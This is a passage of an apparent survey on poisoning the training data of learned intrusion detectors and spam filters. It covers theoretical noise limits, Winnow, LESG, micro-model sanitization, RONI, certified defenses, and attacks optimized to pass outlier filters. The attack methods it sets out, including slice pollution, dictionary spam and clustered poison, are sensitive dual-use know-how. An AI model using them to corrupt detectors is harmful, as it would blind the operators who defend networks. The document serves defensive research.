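A simple method, trying every possible rule and keeping the one that disagrees with the fewest examples, comes close to the limits for fixed rules. But with 100 tokens there are 2^100 possible conjunction signatures, or more than 10^30. By Kearns and Li's formula, about 36,000 examples of each class are enough to choose among them with an error below 5% and 99% confidence, if the malicious rate is below 1.25%. The learner could collect that much data, but it could never check all the signatures.

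The amount of data also grows quickly near the limit. In *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that a learner needs on the order of

*e*/Δ² + *d*/Δ

examples, where Δ is the gap between the malicious rate and the limit, and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. With *e* = 5% and *d* = 10, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that is about 1,500 examples for a gap of one percentage point and 60,000 for a tenth of a point.

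Kearns and Li found a general way to make a fast learner more robust. Suppose the learner needs 1,000 examples and 0.69% of the data is malicious. A batch of 1,000 contains about seven bad examples on average, but roughly one batch in a thousand contains none. The defender therefore runs the learner on thousands of batches and keeps the rule that agrees best with further data. For a learner that needs *s* examples, this works up to a malicious rate of about (ln *s*)/*s*, as long as that rate is also well below the target error. Kearns and Li also showed that an efficient algorithm for learning conjunctions could come close to the theoretical limit only if it improved on the best known approximation for set cover, a classic optimization problem.

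Linear separators, the straight boundaries that linear SVMs use, have a similar gap. Here *γ* is the distance between the true boundary and the nearest honest point, after the data is scaled so that every point lies within 1 of the origin. The perceptron, an early algorithm that adjusts its boundary after each mistake, tolerates a malicious rate on the order of *e* · *γ*. With *e* = 5% and *γ* = 0.01, that is one example in 2,000, ignoring constant factors. A more complicated algorithm improves this by a factor of √log(1/*γ*), about two here. Methods that minimize a convex substitute for the number of errors, such as the SVM's hinge loss, can't beat *e* · *γ* by more than a constant factor.

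Algorithms can tolerate more bad data under some assumptions about the clean data. If it is spread evenly over a ball in *n* dimensions, an efficient algorithm can tolerate a rate of bad data on the order of *e*²/log(*n*/*e*), regardless of the margin, and later algorithms tolerate a rate that is a fixed fraction of *e*. These results don't apply directly to network traffic, which isn't spread evenly over a ball.

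Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compared the two adversaries for efficient learners. If the learner must work for every possible source of data, any class of rules that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with error higher by at most about *η*. If the learner only has to work for one known source, nasty noise can be much harder. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, some classes are efficiently learnable despite malicious noise, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on them when the nasty noise rate is 100 times lower.

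### Counting mistakes with Winnow

Both noise models assume that some of the data for each class is honest. A red herring attack violates this assumption without mislabeling anything.

The theory of online learning makes no assumption about where examples come from. The learner sees one example at a time, predicts its label and is then told the correct one. A mistake bound limits how many predictions the learner can get wrong, even if an adversary chooses the examples. Winnow, which Nick Littlestone published in 1988, has a low mistake bound.

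Suppose a worm requires five tokens and its author adds 400 red herrings. To learn the signature, Winnow gives each of the 405 tokens a weight of 1. For every flow, it adds up the weights of the missing tokens and calls the flow harmless if the total is at least 405. It doubles the weights of the missing tokens when it flags a harmless flow and halves them when it misses an attack.

Every copy of the worm contains the required tokens, so their weights never fall. A harmless flow lacks at least one of them, so each false alarm doubles the weight of at least one required token. After nine doublings that weight is 512, and a flow without the token can't cause another false alarm. With five required tokens, the learner can therefore raise at most 45 false alarms.

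The sum of all the weights limits how many attacks Winnow can miss. The sum starts at 405, each false alarm adds less than 405, and each missed attack removes at least 202.5. Since the sum can't become negative, Winnow misses at most 2 + 2 × 45 = 92 attacks. The dropped red herring attack could make Polygraph's conjunction learner miss 400.

Adding more red herrings helps the attacker little. With 4,000 instead of 400, the limit on missed attacks rises only to 122, because the number of doublings grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The perceptron does much worse on this kind of problem. Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer proved in *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow* that if *k* of *N* tokens matter, an adversary can force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to *kN*. Winnow's bound is proportional to *k* log *N*.

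### Tokens that a learner can't tell apart

Venkataraman, Blum and Song then asked whether any learner could do much better than Winnow. They assumed that the defender has perfect labels and can update the signature after every flow. The worm requires *n* tokens. For each one, the attacker has what they called a reflecting set, which contains *r* tokens, including the real one, that are equally likely, to the learner, to belong to the signature. An attacker can build a reflecting set with red herrings, decoys or a poisoned pool of innocuous traffic.

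The size of these sets depends on the learner. If it only checks how common single tokens are, any rare token can serve as a decoy. If it also checks pairs, the attacker has fewer tokens to choose from, because they must also be rare in combination.

The attacker can send a flow with half the tokens from one set and all the tokens from the others. The flow is an attack only if the included half contains the required token. The learner has no evidence of which half that is, so it has an even chance of misclassifying the flow, and the correct label only halves the set of candidates. The attacker can repeat this about log₂ *r* times for each of the *n* sets, so the learner makes ½ · *n* · log₂ *r* mistakes on average before it identifies the signature. If the learner is deterministic, some choice of required tokens makes all of these predictions wrong, which doubles the number of mistakes.

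The table gives the bounds for five required tokens and sets of 81, or 405 tokens in all, as in the Winnow example.

| Learner | Mistakes an attacker can force | *n* = 5, *r* = 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized | ½ · *n* · log₂ *r*, on average | 16 |
| Deterministic | *n* · log₂ *r* | 32 |
| Must never raise a false alarm | *n* · (*r* − 1) missed attacks | 400 |
| Must never miss an attack | *r*^*n* − 1 false alarms | About 3.5 billion |

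By the same reasoning as before, Winnow makes at most 137 mistakes of both kinds in this example, so no deterministic learner can improve on that guarantee by more than a factor of about four.

Learners that may make only one kind of mistake do far worse. A learner that must never raise a false alarm has to keep every token that might be required, as Polygraph's conjunction learner does, so the dropped red herring attack does as much harm as the bound allows. A learner that must never miss an attack has to flag every flow that contains any possible signature, and a harmless flow may rule out only one of the 3.5 billion possible signatures. If the learner may miss a single attack, the bound on false alarms falls to 59,048.

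In the worm model described earlier, 32 missed attacks would let the worm infect about 3% of the vulnerable hosts, while 400 would let it infect about a third. But some of the 32 mistakes may be false alarms, which would often hurt nobody because the attacker created the blocked flows.

Venkataraman and colleagues therefore also considered a learner that only has to be right about attacks and the kinds of traffic that regularly occur. The bound then depends on the overlap *d*, the largest share of the signature's tokens that appear together in normal traffic. For a learner that uses linear separators, as Winnow does, the attacker can force

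log(*r*) / log(1/*d*)

mistakes. With sets of 81 tokens, that is about three mistakes if the overlap is 20%, six if it is 50% and 20 if it is 80%. They concluded that learning signatures from byte patterns might work when the overlap is small and the labels are accurate. The Apache exploit looks like a hard case, since its overlap is large.

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a learner that receives honest examples mixed with ones an attacker wrote, all correctly labeled. The learner may abstain, much as a detector might pass a doubtful flow to a slower check. Its error total is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of needless abstentions on honest examples. Over *T* rounds, an attacker can make this total grow like √*T* even for some very simple classes of rules. If the learner knows the distribution of honest examples, the total grows only like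 log *T*. Over a million flows, ignoring constant factors, the totals would be about 1,000 and 14. A trustworthy record of ordinary traffic would therefore be valuable, though the result assumes that the learner knows the full distribution, and a record provides only a sample of it.

### A feature the attacker can't vary freely

These lower bounds depend on the attacker's ability to produce convincing decoys. *Network-based and Attack-resilient Length Signature Generation for Zero-day Polymorphic Worms* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2007) makes this difficult by basing signatures on the length of parts of a message. Many worms of the time worked by overflowing a buffer, which requires some part of the message to be longer than the buffer.

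The LESG system divides each message into the fields that its protocol defines. Each signature specifies a field and a maximum length, and flags any flow in which that field is longer. For a worm that attacked DNS servers with a field of 493 bytes, LESG set the cutoff between 284 and 296 bytes and raised no false alarms in 4.4 million ordinary flows.

LESG considers only signatures that match at most 0.1% of normal traffic. It first adds each signature that matches none and covers at least another 1% of the suspicious pool. It then adds signatures that match some normal traffic, but only if each covers at least another 5%.

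These rules limit the damage even if decoys, which Hamsa's guarantee didn't cover, make up 90% of the suspicious pool. LESG leaves out the correct signature only if the worm copies missed by its other signatures make up less than 1% of the pool. The worm makes up the other 10%, so fewer than one in ten of its copies can escape. The decoys can add at most 18 signatures that match normal traffic, because each signature has to cover 5% of the pool. At 0.1% false positives each, these signatures add at most 1.8% in total.

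The 10% figure assumes that normal traffic never exceeds the correct cutoff. If any does, the correct signature has to meet the 5% requirement instead, and the limit on missed copies rises to 50%. The tests used only random noise, up to 80% of the pool, so the evidence about decoys comes from the proof.

A worm's author could still start with very long inputs and shorten them step by step. To limit this, LESG places the cutoff halfway between the longest harmless length and the shortest worm length observed so far. An attacker who starts 4,096 bytes above the minimum can then force only about 12 updates.

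The guarantee also assumes that an attacker can't change the lengths in the normal pool. The limit on false positives is 0.1%, so LESG would reject the correct cutoff if slightly more than that share of the pool were long messages. Li, Wang and colleagues argued that poisoning even 1% of so much traffic would be hard. In their data for SNMP, a protocol for managing network devices, the normal pool held about 13,000 flows, so 14 long ones would have been enough. The attacker could send them to machines that don't run the vulnerable software.

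LESG works only for buffer overflows, and not for all of them. Of the 18 vulnerabilities the researchers examined, one had no length signature. It was in a file server, where an attacker could overflow the buffer by nesting directories until the full path was too long, using only commands of normal length.

### Applying the theory to real detectors

The malicious-noise limit was of little practical use to builders of signature generators because attackers could easily exceed it. In the decoy attack on Polygraph, half the suspicious pool was fake, and at a malicious rate of 50% the formula *η*/(1 − *η*) gives an error of 100%, so it guarantees nothing. LESG can do better at 90% because it relies on a fact about the attack that the general theory doesn't assume.

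The limit may be too pessimistic for other networks. It applies when two plausible rules disagree about a specific share of the traffic, and an attacker may not find such a pair.

The guarantees also concern average error, whereas an intruder usually cares about one exploit. At a malicious rate of 1%, the theory permits an error of about 1%, which may include that exploit. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) pointed out that the classic work didn't consider attackers who aim at particular inputs. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) showed that such attackers can do far more damage, adding an error on the order of √(*dη*) even for the best possible learner, where *d* is again the VC dimension. With *d* = 10 and 0.1% of the data poisoned, that is about 10%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Even this requires a randomized learner, since a small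 amount of poison can push a deterministic learner's error close to 100%.

The formulas treat *η* as given, but on an open network the attacker decides how much traffic to send. To rely on the formulas, a defender has to limit each sender's share of the training data or find and remove the attacker's samples before training.

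## Cleaning the training data: sanitization defenses

To remove an attacker's samples before training, a defender first has to recognize them, which is the task the detector is being trained to do. Designers of anomaly detectors often avoided this problem by assuming that their training traffic contained no attacks. Real traffic does contain attacks, and nobody can check millions of packets by hand. A detector that trains on an attack learns to treat it as normal and misses it later, even if nobody poisoned the data on purpose.

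Medvet and Bartoli (2007), in *On the Effects of Learning Set Corruption in Anomaly-Based Detection*, studied corrupted training data using a program that monitors websites for defacement, in which an intruder replaces a site's pages. They trained three kinds of anomaly detector on corrupted data and measured the effect on false positives and false negatives. They also devised a procedure for detecting whether a training set is corrupted, and reported very good results until almost half of the set was corrupted. An operator warned by this procedure still has to find the bad samples or collect new data.

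### Letting slices of traffic vote

Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons* (2008), proposed a way to find them without labels. They assumed that any particular attack appears only for a short time, as when a worm breaks out and administrators then patch or disconnect the infected machines. A detector trained on a few hours of traffic from before or after the attack should therefore find it abnormal. The method has five steps:

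1. Cut the training traffic into slices of a few hours each.
2. Train a small model, called a micro-model, on each slice.
3. Test every packet of the training data, or of a second set of traffic, against all the micro-models.
4. Discard the packets that too many micro-models find abnormal.
5. Train the final detector on the rest.

For a packet *P*, let *L*ᵢ be 1 if micro-model *i* finds it abnormal and 0 if not, and let *w*ᵢ be the weight of that micro-model's vote. The packet's score is

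score(*P*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

and the packet stays if its score is at most *V*, the voting threshold. With simple voting, all weights are equal. With weighted voting, which worked slightly better, the weight is the number of packets in the slice.

Suppose a server's traffic is split into five slices, each micro-model accepts only requests that appeared in its own slice, all votes count equally, and *V* is 0.4.

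| Request | Slices containing it | "Abnormal" votes | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home page | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 | Kept |
| Timetable | 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 0.4 | Kept |
| One-day survey | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | Discarded |
| Exploit sent once | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | Discarded |
| Exploit sent repeatedly | 1, 3, 5 | 2 | 0.4 | Kept |

The method discards both the survey and the exploit because they are rare. Cretu and colleagues intended this, since they wanted the final model to contain only regular traffic, but the detector may then raise an alarm at the next survey. The exploit in the last row survives because it appears in three of the five slices. In general, an attack survives if the micro-models that have learned it hold at least 1 − *V* of the total weight.

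Under weighted voting, an attacker might also keep his exploit in the training data by sending a lot of harmless traffic in the same few hours. If slice 2 then held six times as many packets as each of the others, the exploit sent once would score 4/10, or 0.4, and would stay in the data.

Shorter time slices confine an attack to fewer micro-models, but a micro-model trained on too little traffic classifies ordinary packets as abnormal. Cretu and colleagues tried slices of 3, 6 and 12 hours, and 3 hours worked best. They also chose the threshold by experiment. A lower threshold discards more attacks but also more legitimate traffic, and values between 0.15 and 0.45 worked best on their busiest server.

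### PAYL and Anagram before and after cleaning

They tested the method on PAYL and Anagram. PAYL learns how often each byte value occurs in packets of a given length, and raises an alarm when a packet's mix of bytes is too far from the average for its length. Anagram records every byte string of a fixed length that occurs in the training data, and raises an alarm when the share of a packet's strings that are new exceeds a limit, which was 40% in these tests. If an attack is in the training data, Anagram has already recorded all of its strings, so it gives the attack the lowest possible score.

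The data came from three servers and covered 500 hours. Cretu and colleagues used 300 hours to train 100 micro-models, 100 hours to build the cleaned model and 100 for testing. The test traffic contained between 70 and 99 attack packets per server, from four attacks on phpBB, a web forum program. The training data contained the same kinds of attack.

| Detector and server | Attacks detected, before | Attacks detected, after | False positives, before | False positives, after |
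|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| PAYL, www1 | 0% | 76.76% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| PAYL, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| PAYL, lists | 64.19% | 86.54% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Sanitization greatly improved Anagram, which raised relatively few false alarms. On www1, it caught all 99 attack packets and raised about 780 false alarms in 100 hours, or eight an hour. PAYL caught 76 of the packets and raised about 51,000 false alarms, more than 500 an hour. Cleaning the training data couldn't fully fix PAYL because it looks at the mix of bytes in a packet, and in some of these attacks that mix was close to that of ordinary traffic.

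PAYL's large improvement on the lists server started from a baseline no better than chance, since before cleaning it had flagged attacks and ordinary packets at the same rate. Cretu and colleagues traced the false alarms to its model for 161-byte packets. The micro-models labeled those packets abnormal, so the cleaned detector had no model for that length and used the one for 178 bytes instead.

The detection rates cover only attacks that the researchers knew were in the traffic. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best detection, which an operator without labeled attacks couldn't have done. In another test, Cretu and colleagues added several worms to the traffic, including Code Red, and the detectors trained on cleaned data caught them all.

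To deal with false alarms, they proposed sending every flagged packet to a closely monitored copy of the server, which would process harmless requests normally and detect real attacks. One such monitor made a server about 44 times slower. With that slowdown, the average request to www1 would take 4% longer with Anagram, but almost four times as long with PAYL.

### An attack that lasts through most slices

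The voting fails if the attack is in most of the slices. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues had already identified this weakness in *Data Sanitization* (2007), an earlier version of the work. In 2008 they tested it by adding one of the forum attacks to all 100 slices and to the traffic used for the cleaned model. With a threshold of 0.35, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the server.

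This attack may need very little traffic. Anagram records whether a string has occurred, not how often, so a single copy of the exploit could be enough to poison a slice. With equal votes and a threshold of 0.35, the attacker has to poison 65 of the 100 slices, which he could do in just over eight days by sending one packet every three hours. He would also need to put a copy in the traffic used to build the final model. Kloft and Laskov's limit on moving a centroid depends on the attacker's share of the traffic, whereas this attack depends mainly on how long he keeps sending packets.

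Polymorphism doesn't help the attacker. When Cretu and colleagues put 20 differently disguised samples of attack code into each slice, all the micro-models still flagged as abnormal the 100 samples in the final training traffic. On average, 82% of the strings in those samples were new to the micro-models. To poison most slices, an attacker has to keep sending bytes that he will use again.

### Sharing models of abnormal traffic

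They proposed that sites share models of abnormal traffic, which each site trains on the packets it has discarded. If one site's training data is full of an exploit that another site has filtered out, the first site can use the other's model to find it. Models of normal traffic would be less useful to share because they differ too much from site to site.

Cretu and colleagues tried two ways of using the shared models with Anagram. The faster way is to delete from the local model every string that also occurs in another site's abnormal model. The slower way is to remove the training packets that another site's abnormal model recognizes, then retrain the local model. They poisoned one server at a time with each of the four forum attacks and kept the other two servers clean.

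| | Attacks detected | False positives | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 45–52% | 0.10–0.27% | – |
| After deleting shared strings | 100% | 0.24–0.71% | 14–26 seconds |
| After removing packets and retraining | 100% | 0.10–0.26% | 11–33 minutes |

Deleting strings causes more false alarms because a string that is rare at one site may be common at another. On www1, deletion removed about 65,000 of the model's 1.16 million strings, while retraining reduced the model by only 231 strings.

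These tests depend on another site having received the same exploit and filtered it out. If an attacker sends the exploit to only one site, no other site has a record of it to share. Cretu and colleagues argued that an attacker would need a lot of resources to poison every site at once, but this attack doesn't require that. A dishonest member of the group could also put ordinary traffic into its abnormal model, causing false alarms at other sites, much as in an allergy attack. Cretu and colleagues acknowledged this danger but left it to future work.

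### Choosing the settings automatically

Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* (2009), removed the need to choose the slice length and threshold by hand. Their program examines traffic in ten-minute windows. For each window, it divides the number of new strings by the number of distinct strings seen since the slice began. This ratio starts high, and the program ends the slice when the ratio levels off. On both servers they tested, the average slice lasted about two hours and 20 minutes.

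To choose the threshold, the program ignores the packets that every micro-model accepts, since no threshold would discard them. It also leaves aside those that every micro-model rejects. Let *p*(*V*) be the share of the remaining packets that a threshold of *V* would keep. The program picks the *V* that maximizes

*p*(*V*) − *V*

For example, suppose thresholds of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.6 would keep 50%, 90% and 95% of these packets. Subtracting each threshold from the fraction kept gives 0.3, 0.55 and 0.35, so the program picks the threshold with the largest difference, which is 0.35. Raising the threshold further would admit few more packets, and most micro-models reject those. If no threshold gives a large difference, the micro-models can't separate normal from abnormal traffic, and the program can warn the operator.

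With these settings, Anagram detected 92.92% of attacks on www1 with 0.16% false positives, compared with 100% and 0.10% when people chose the settings. On the lists server, the results were the same either way. These results are better evidence for the method than the earlier ones, because the program used no knowledge of the attacks.

The 2009 version also updates its model over time. It keeps 25 micro-models, covering about 75 hours, and replaces the oldest whenever it completes a new one. When Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues switched between two sets of traffic recorded several months apart on the same server, a fixed model flagged about 7% of packets, while the updating model soon returned to flagging less than 1%.

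But they admitted that the program can't tell a legitimate change from an attack that slowly pollutes most of the micro-models. Updating also shortens the time an attacker needs. With equal votes and a threshold of 0.35, an exploit has to appear in 17 of the 25 slices, which takes about two days instead of eight. The attacker doesn't know the current settings, though, and would have to guess them or try repeatedly. The designers of IDES had faced the same problem twenty years earlier.

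### Testing what each message does to accuracy

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), judged a sample by its effect on the learner, rather than by how unusual it is, as micro-models do. They attacked SpamBayes, a learned filter with more than 700,000 downloads, by sending it spam that contained an entire English dictionary. When the filter trained on these messages, it learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, it misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from using it. However, the messages were so long that twice that number contained about seven times as many words as the rest of the training set.

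The Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) defense tests each new message before a spam filter trains on it. RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the mail the filter already has. It trains the filter on the 20 messages, with and without the new one, and compares how many of the 50 each version classifies correctly. It does this with five different samples and rejects the message if including it reduces the average number of correct classifications too much.

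Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 dictionary messages of seven kinds. Every dictionary message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while no ordinary spam message added more than 4.4 such errors. A threshold between these values separated the two groups perfectly. They called the experiment preliminary. The gap isn't wide, since one ordinary message can have a large effect on a filter trained on only 20 others.

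RONI failed against a "focused" attack, which aims to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker fills his spam with words he expects that email to contain. In one test with 300 such messages, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targeted emails. RONI measures little harm from these messages because the email they are meant to block hasn't arrived yet and isn't among the 50 emails it checks.

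The method also takes a lot of computation. If the same five samples are reused for every message, screening 10,000 messages requires about 50,000 short training runs and 2.5 million test classifications. That may be acceptable for a filter that only counts words, but it is less so for a learner that trains slowly. Because RONI tests messages one at a time, an attacker might also spread the dictionary over many messages that each do too little damage to be rejected, though Nelson and colleagues did not test this.

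### Calculating the worst an attacker can do

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated an upper bound on the damage from any attack when the defender removes outliers and then trains a classifier such as an SVM. They assumed that the attacker can add training points but can't change existing ones.

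Their filter allows a point only if it is close enough to the average of its class. It measures this distance in two ways, in all directions together and along the line between the two class averages. Let *ε* be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. For any classifier *θ*, the loss that the attacker can cause is at most about

(average loss of *θ* on clean data) + *ε* · (largest loss of *θ* on any point the filter allows)

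Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss, so the total can't be higher than it would be for any given classifier *θ*. Suppose *θ* has an average hinge loss of 0.02 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any point that passes the filter. With *ε* = 30%, the total is at most 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.08. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the attacker can't push the error much above 8%. The method searches for the *θ* that gives the lowest limit, and the search also produces a strong attack.

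Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed that the filter knew the true class averages. On images of the digits 1 and 7, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison, and they certified that none would raise it above about 7%. For photographs of dogs and fish, the certified limit was 10%. But on IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained almost 90,000 different words, many of them irrelevant to the reviewer's verdict, so an attacker could build harmful reviews in many ways that looked normal to the filter.

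A real defender has to calculate the averages from data that may contain poison. With up to 5% poison, both sets of images were still safe. With 30% poison, the error on the digits rose from 1% to 40%. The attack put nearly all its points in one place, which moved the class average and therefore the region the filter allowed.

The certificates are approximate because they assume that the training data represents future data well and that removing outliers does little harm to the clean data. Calculating them also requires a clean dataset, so they can help someone choose a filter but can't guarantee the safety of a detector in use.

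### Attacks built to pass the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then designed attacks to pass five common outlier filters for SVMs. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class, but judged this differently:

- by distance from the class average;
- by the same distance, measured only along the line between the class averages;
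- by how badly a classifier trained on all the data fitted the point;
- by distance from the main directions of variation, as in PCA;
- by distance from the fifth-nearest other point.

None of the earlier attacks they tried could get past these filters, but their own attacks could, with only 3% poison. About 124 poisoned emails raised the error of a spam filter trained on emails from Enron, an energy company, from 3% to 24%. The error on the IMDB reviews rose from 12% to 29%.

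The attacks relied on placing poisoned points together. A filter that checks a point's neighbors flags a lone point far from the clean data, but not if the attacker puts several more points next to it. Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can concentrate all the poison in two places, one for each class, without making it less effective against an SVM. Filters that use class averages are harder to evade this way, so the attacks also restricted the poison to points those filters would allow.

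In one version, the attacker first chooses a faulty classifier that he wants the defender to learn. When a classifier has been trained, the pulls on its boundary from the training points and the margin term cancel out. The attacker therefore calculates the net pull on his chosen boundary without any poison, then looks for poison points that pass the filters and cancel that pull. This way, he doesn't have to retrain the classifier after every small change to the poison. On the spam data, this method reached an error of 17% in 27 seconds, while a gradient-based method took almost five hours.

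The attack also defeats the filter that removes badly fitted points. The attacker chooses points that fit the wrong classifier he is trying to produce, so they don't stand out if the attack works. Making the SVM less sensitive to individual points didn't reliably help either. It could make the attack more damaging, because the SVM was then less able to fit the few poisoned points without moving the boundary for everything else.

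The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's whole procedure, and could choose his own labels. An outsider sending traffic to a network would usually know less, and filtering did stop attacks that weren't designed to evade it, so the results don't rule it out as a defense. But all five filters assume that poisoned data looks unusual, and the experiments show that it doesn't have to.

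Research from 2026 has not overturned this result. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tested anomaly detectors on contaminated training data, but it describes its attacks as weaker than those an attacker with full knowledge of the system could optimize. It also kept the data for setting alarm thresholds clean, which a real operator may be unable to do. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) argues that deep-learning detectors make cleaning more important, because they easily memorize attacks in their training data. Removing attacks that got in by accident is easier than removing poison designed to pass the filter, so success at removing accidental contamination is weak evidence that a method can remove deliberate poison.

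## Robust statistics and ensembles as defenses

A defender can keep all the data, without trying to find the bad samples, and limit how much any small part of it can change the result. One method replaces averages and variances with estimates that a minority of bad values can't move far. The other trains many models on different parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

### One bad number in seven

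Suppose a server receives 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12 and 13 requests in seven consecutive seconds. The mean and the median are both 11. If an attacker changes the 13 to 1,300, the mean rises to about 195, but the median stays at 11 because it depends only on the middle value.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the largest fraction of bad data it can tolerate without letting an attacker make its output arbitrarily wrong. The mean's breakdown point is zero, because a single bad value can move it any distance. If an attacker controls three of seven values and the other four lie between 9 and 13, he can't push the median outside that range. If he controls four, he can put it anywhere. The median's breakdown point is therefore three in seven for this sample, and close to 50% for large samples.

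Influence is how far a single value can move the estimate, depending on where that value lies. Raising one of the seven values by 70 raises the mean by 10, and larger changes move it further without limit. Changing one value can move the median only as far as its neighbors, 10 or 12.

Measures of spread differ in the same way. The attacker's change raises the standard deviation of the numbers from 1.4 to 487. The median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median, stays at 1. *XFED* (2026), a paper on poisoning models that many parties train together, explains that multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation for Gaussian data.

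Inflating the standard deviation also makes the 1,300 harder to detect. It is only about 2.3 standard deviations from the new mean, so a rule that flags values more than three standard deviations away would miss it. (With seven numbers, no value can be more than 2.27 standard deviations from the mean.) But the 1,300 is 869 scaled MADs from the median, far beyond the cutoff of 3.5 that *XFED* cites from the statistical literature.

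### ANTIDOTE: a robust detector for backbone traffic

Rubinstein and colleagues applied this idea to the detector that their chaff had defeated. Ordinary PCA picks the direction in which the traffic has the greatest variance, and an attacker can inflate variance as easily as the standard deviation above. Their detector, ANTIDOTE, uses PCA-Grid, a method by Croux and colleagues that looks instead for the direction with the greatest MAD. No simple formula gives this direction, so the program tries a grid of angles in one plane at a time, keeps the best and repeats with a finer grid. It finds each further direction the same way, searching only those at right angles to the ones it has already found.

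In the earlier example of two links, A and B, clean traffic varied mostly along the diagonal. If an attacker sends 100 units of chaff over link B in a random 5% of the intervals, PCA's normal direction turns from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.10, 0.99), almost exactly onto link B. The squared residual of the 8-unit flood on that link falls from 32 to 0.7. The alarm threshold rises from about 11 to about 500, because the everyday variation on link A no longer fits the model. The MAD along the diagonal rises only from 6.7 to about 7.2, and by the same proportion in nearby directions, so PCA-Grid still picks the diagonal.

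ANTIDOTE also replaces the threshold formula, which assumed roughly Gaussian traffic. It instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, using robust estimates. If residuals follow a Laplace distribution, a Gaussian cutoff meant to produce one false alarm per 1,000 measurements produces about six.

The new threshold makes the detector less sensitive to floods if the traffic is Gaussian. In the clean two-link example, fitting the Laplace distribution to the median and MAD of the residuals' sizes raises the smallest flood on link B that triggers an alarm from about 4.7 units to 6.0.

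*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that poisoning had little effect on the robust model in the experiments. In *Integrity Attack Case Study*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) reported that the robust model had a significantly lower false positive rate than ordinary PCA when both were poisoned.

### Chaff that a robust measure doesn't remove

The breakdown point doesn't explain these results, because it is a limit on the share of bad measurements, and ANTIDOTE's attackers could alter most measurements. If traffic is above average half the time, the locally informed attacker alters about half of the measurements, which is already the most that any breakdown-point guarantee covers.

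In the two-link example, suppose the attacker doubles every excess over the average on link B. PCA's normal direction turns by about 12 degrees and the direction with the greatest MAD turns by about 8, so the robust detector does better, but the attack still partly works. If he can make traffic on link B vary three times as much in every interval, as in the original version of the example, PCA-Grid has no advantage. The poisoned traffic is still roughly Gaussian, so the variance and the MAD are greatest in the same direction.

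The real network was probably easier to defend than this example. Most of Abilene's flows were small, with almost no traffic except in occasional spikes. Chaff that follows such a flow is concentrated in a few intervals, which have little effect on the MAD. If this explanation is right, ANTIDOTE should be weakest against moderate chaff that stays nearly constant over the week, and an attacker who knows about the defense would presumably send that kind.

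Another form of robust PCA, principal component pursuit, splits the table of measurements into a regular part and a part that is zero almost everywhere. It also relies on the poison being confined to a few entries of the table.

Classical robust methods have done worse against optimized poison. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tested defenses for regression, in which a model predicts a number, including Huber regression, which limits the influence of badly fitted points, and RANSAC, which fits many small random samples and keeps a model that agrees with most of the data. Neither was consistently effective, and both sometimes did worse than no defense. The same was true of RONI, the spam filter defense that tests each message's effect. A poisoned point can pull the fitted line so close to itself that the point no longer looks badly fitted.

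Only the paper's own defense, TRIM, worked consistently. It fits the model to the points with the smallest errors, recalculates all the errors, and repeats.

### Bagging: many classifiers, each missing some of the data

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is a general method for making classifiers more stable. Leo Breiman published it in 1996. It draws *n* points at random from a training set of *n*, putting each one back before the next draw, so some points appear several times and others not at all. It trains a classifier on this resample, repeats the process many times, and takes a majority vote of the classifiers.

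In *Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks* (2011), Biggio, Corona and colleagues proposed bagging as a defense. They argued that poisoned points are a kind of outlier, and earlier work had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers. They tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and on an intrusion detector for web applications, and called the preliminary results very promising.

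The chance that a given point is missing from a resample is

(1 − 1/*n*)^*n* ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 37%

so even a single poisoned point is in 63% of the resamples, and most of the classifiers train on it. With five poisoned points, only 0.7% of the resamples contain none. Ordinary bagging therefore can't rely on a clean majority. It may still help when the damage depends on many poisoned points acting together, since their number varies from one resample to the next, but on average their share of each resample is the same as in the full data.

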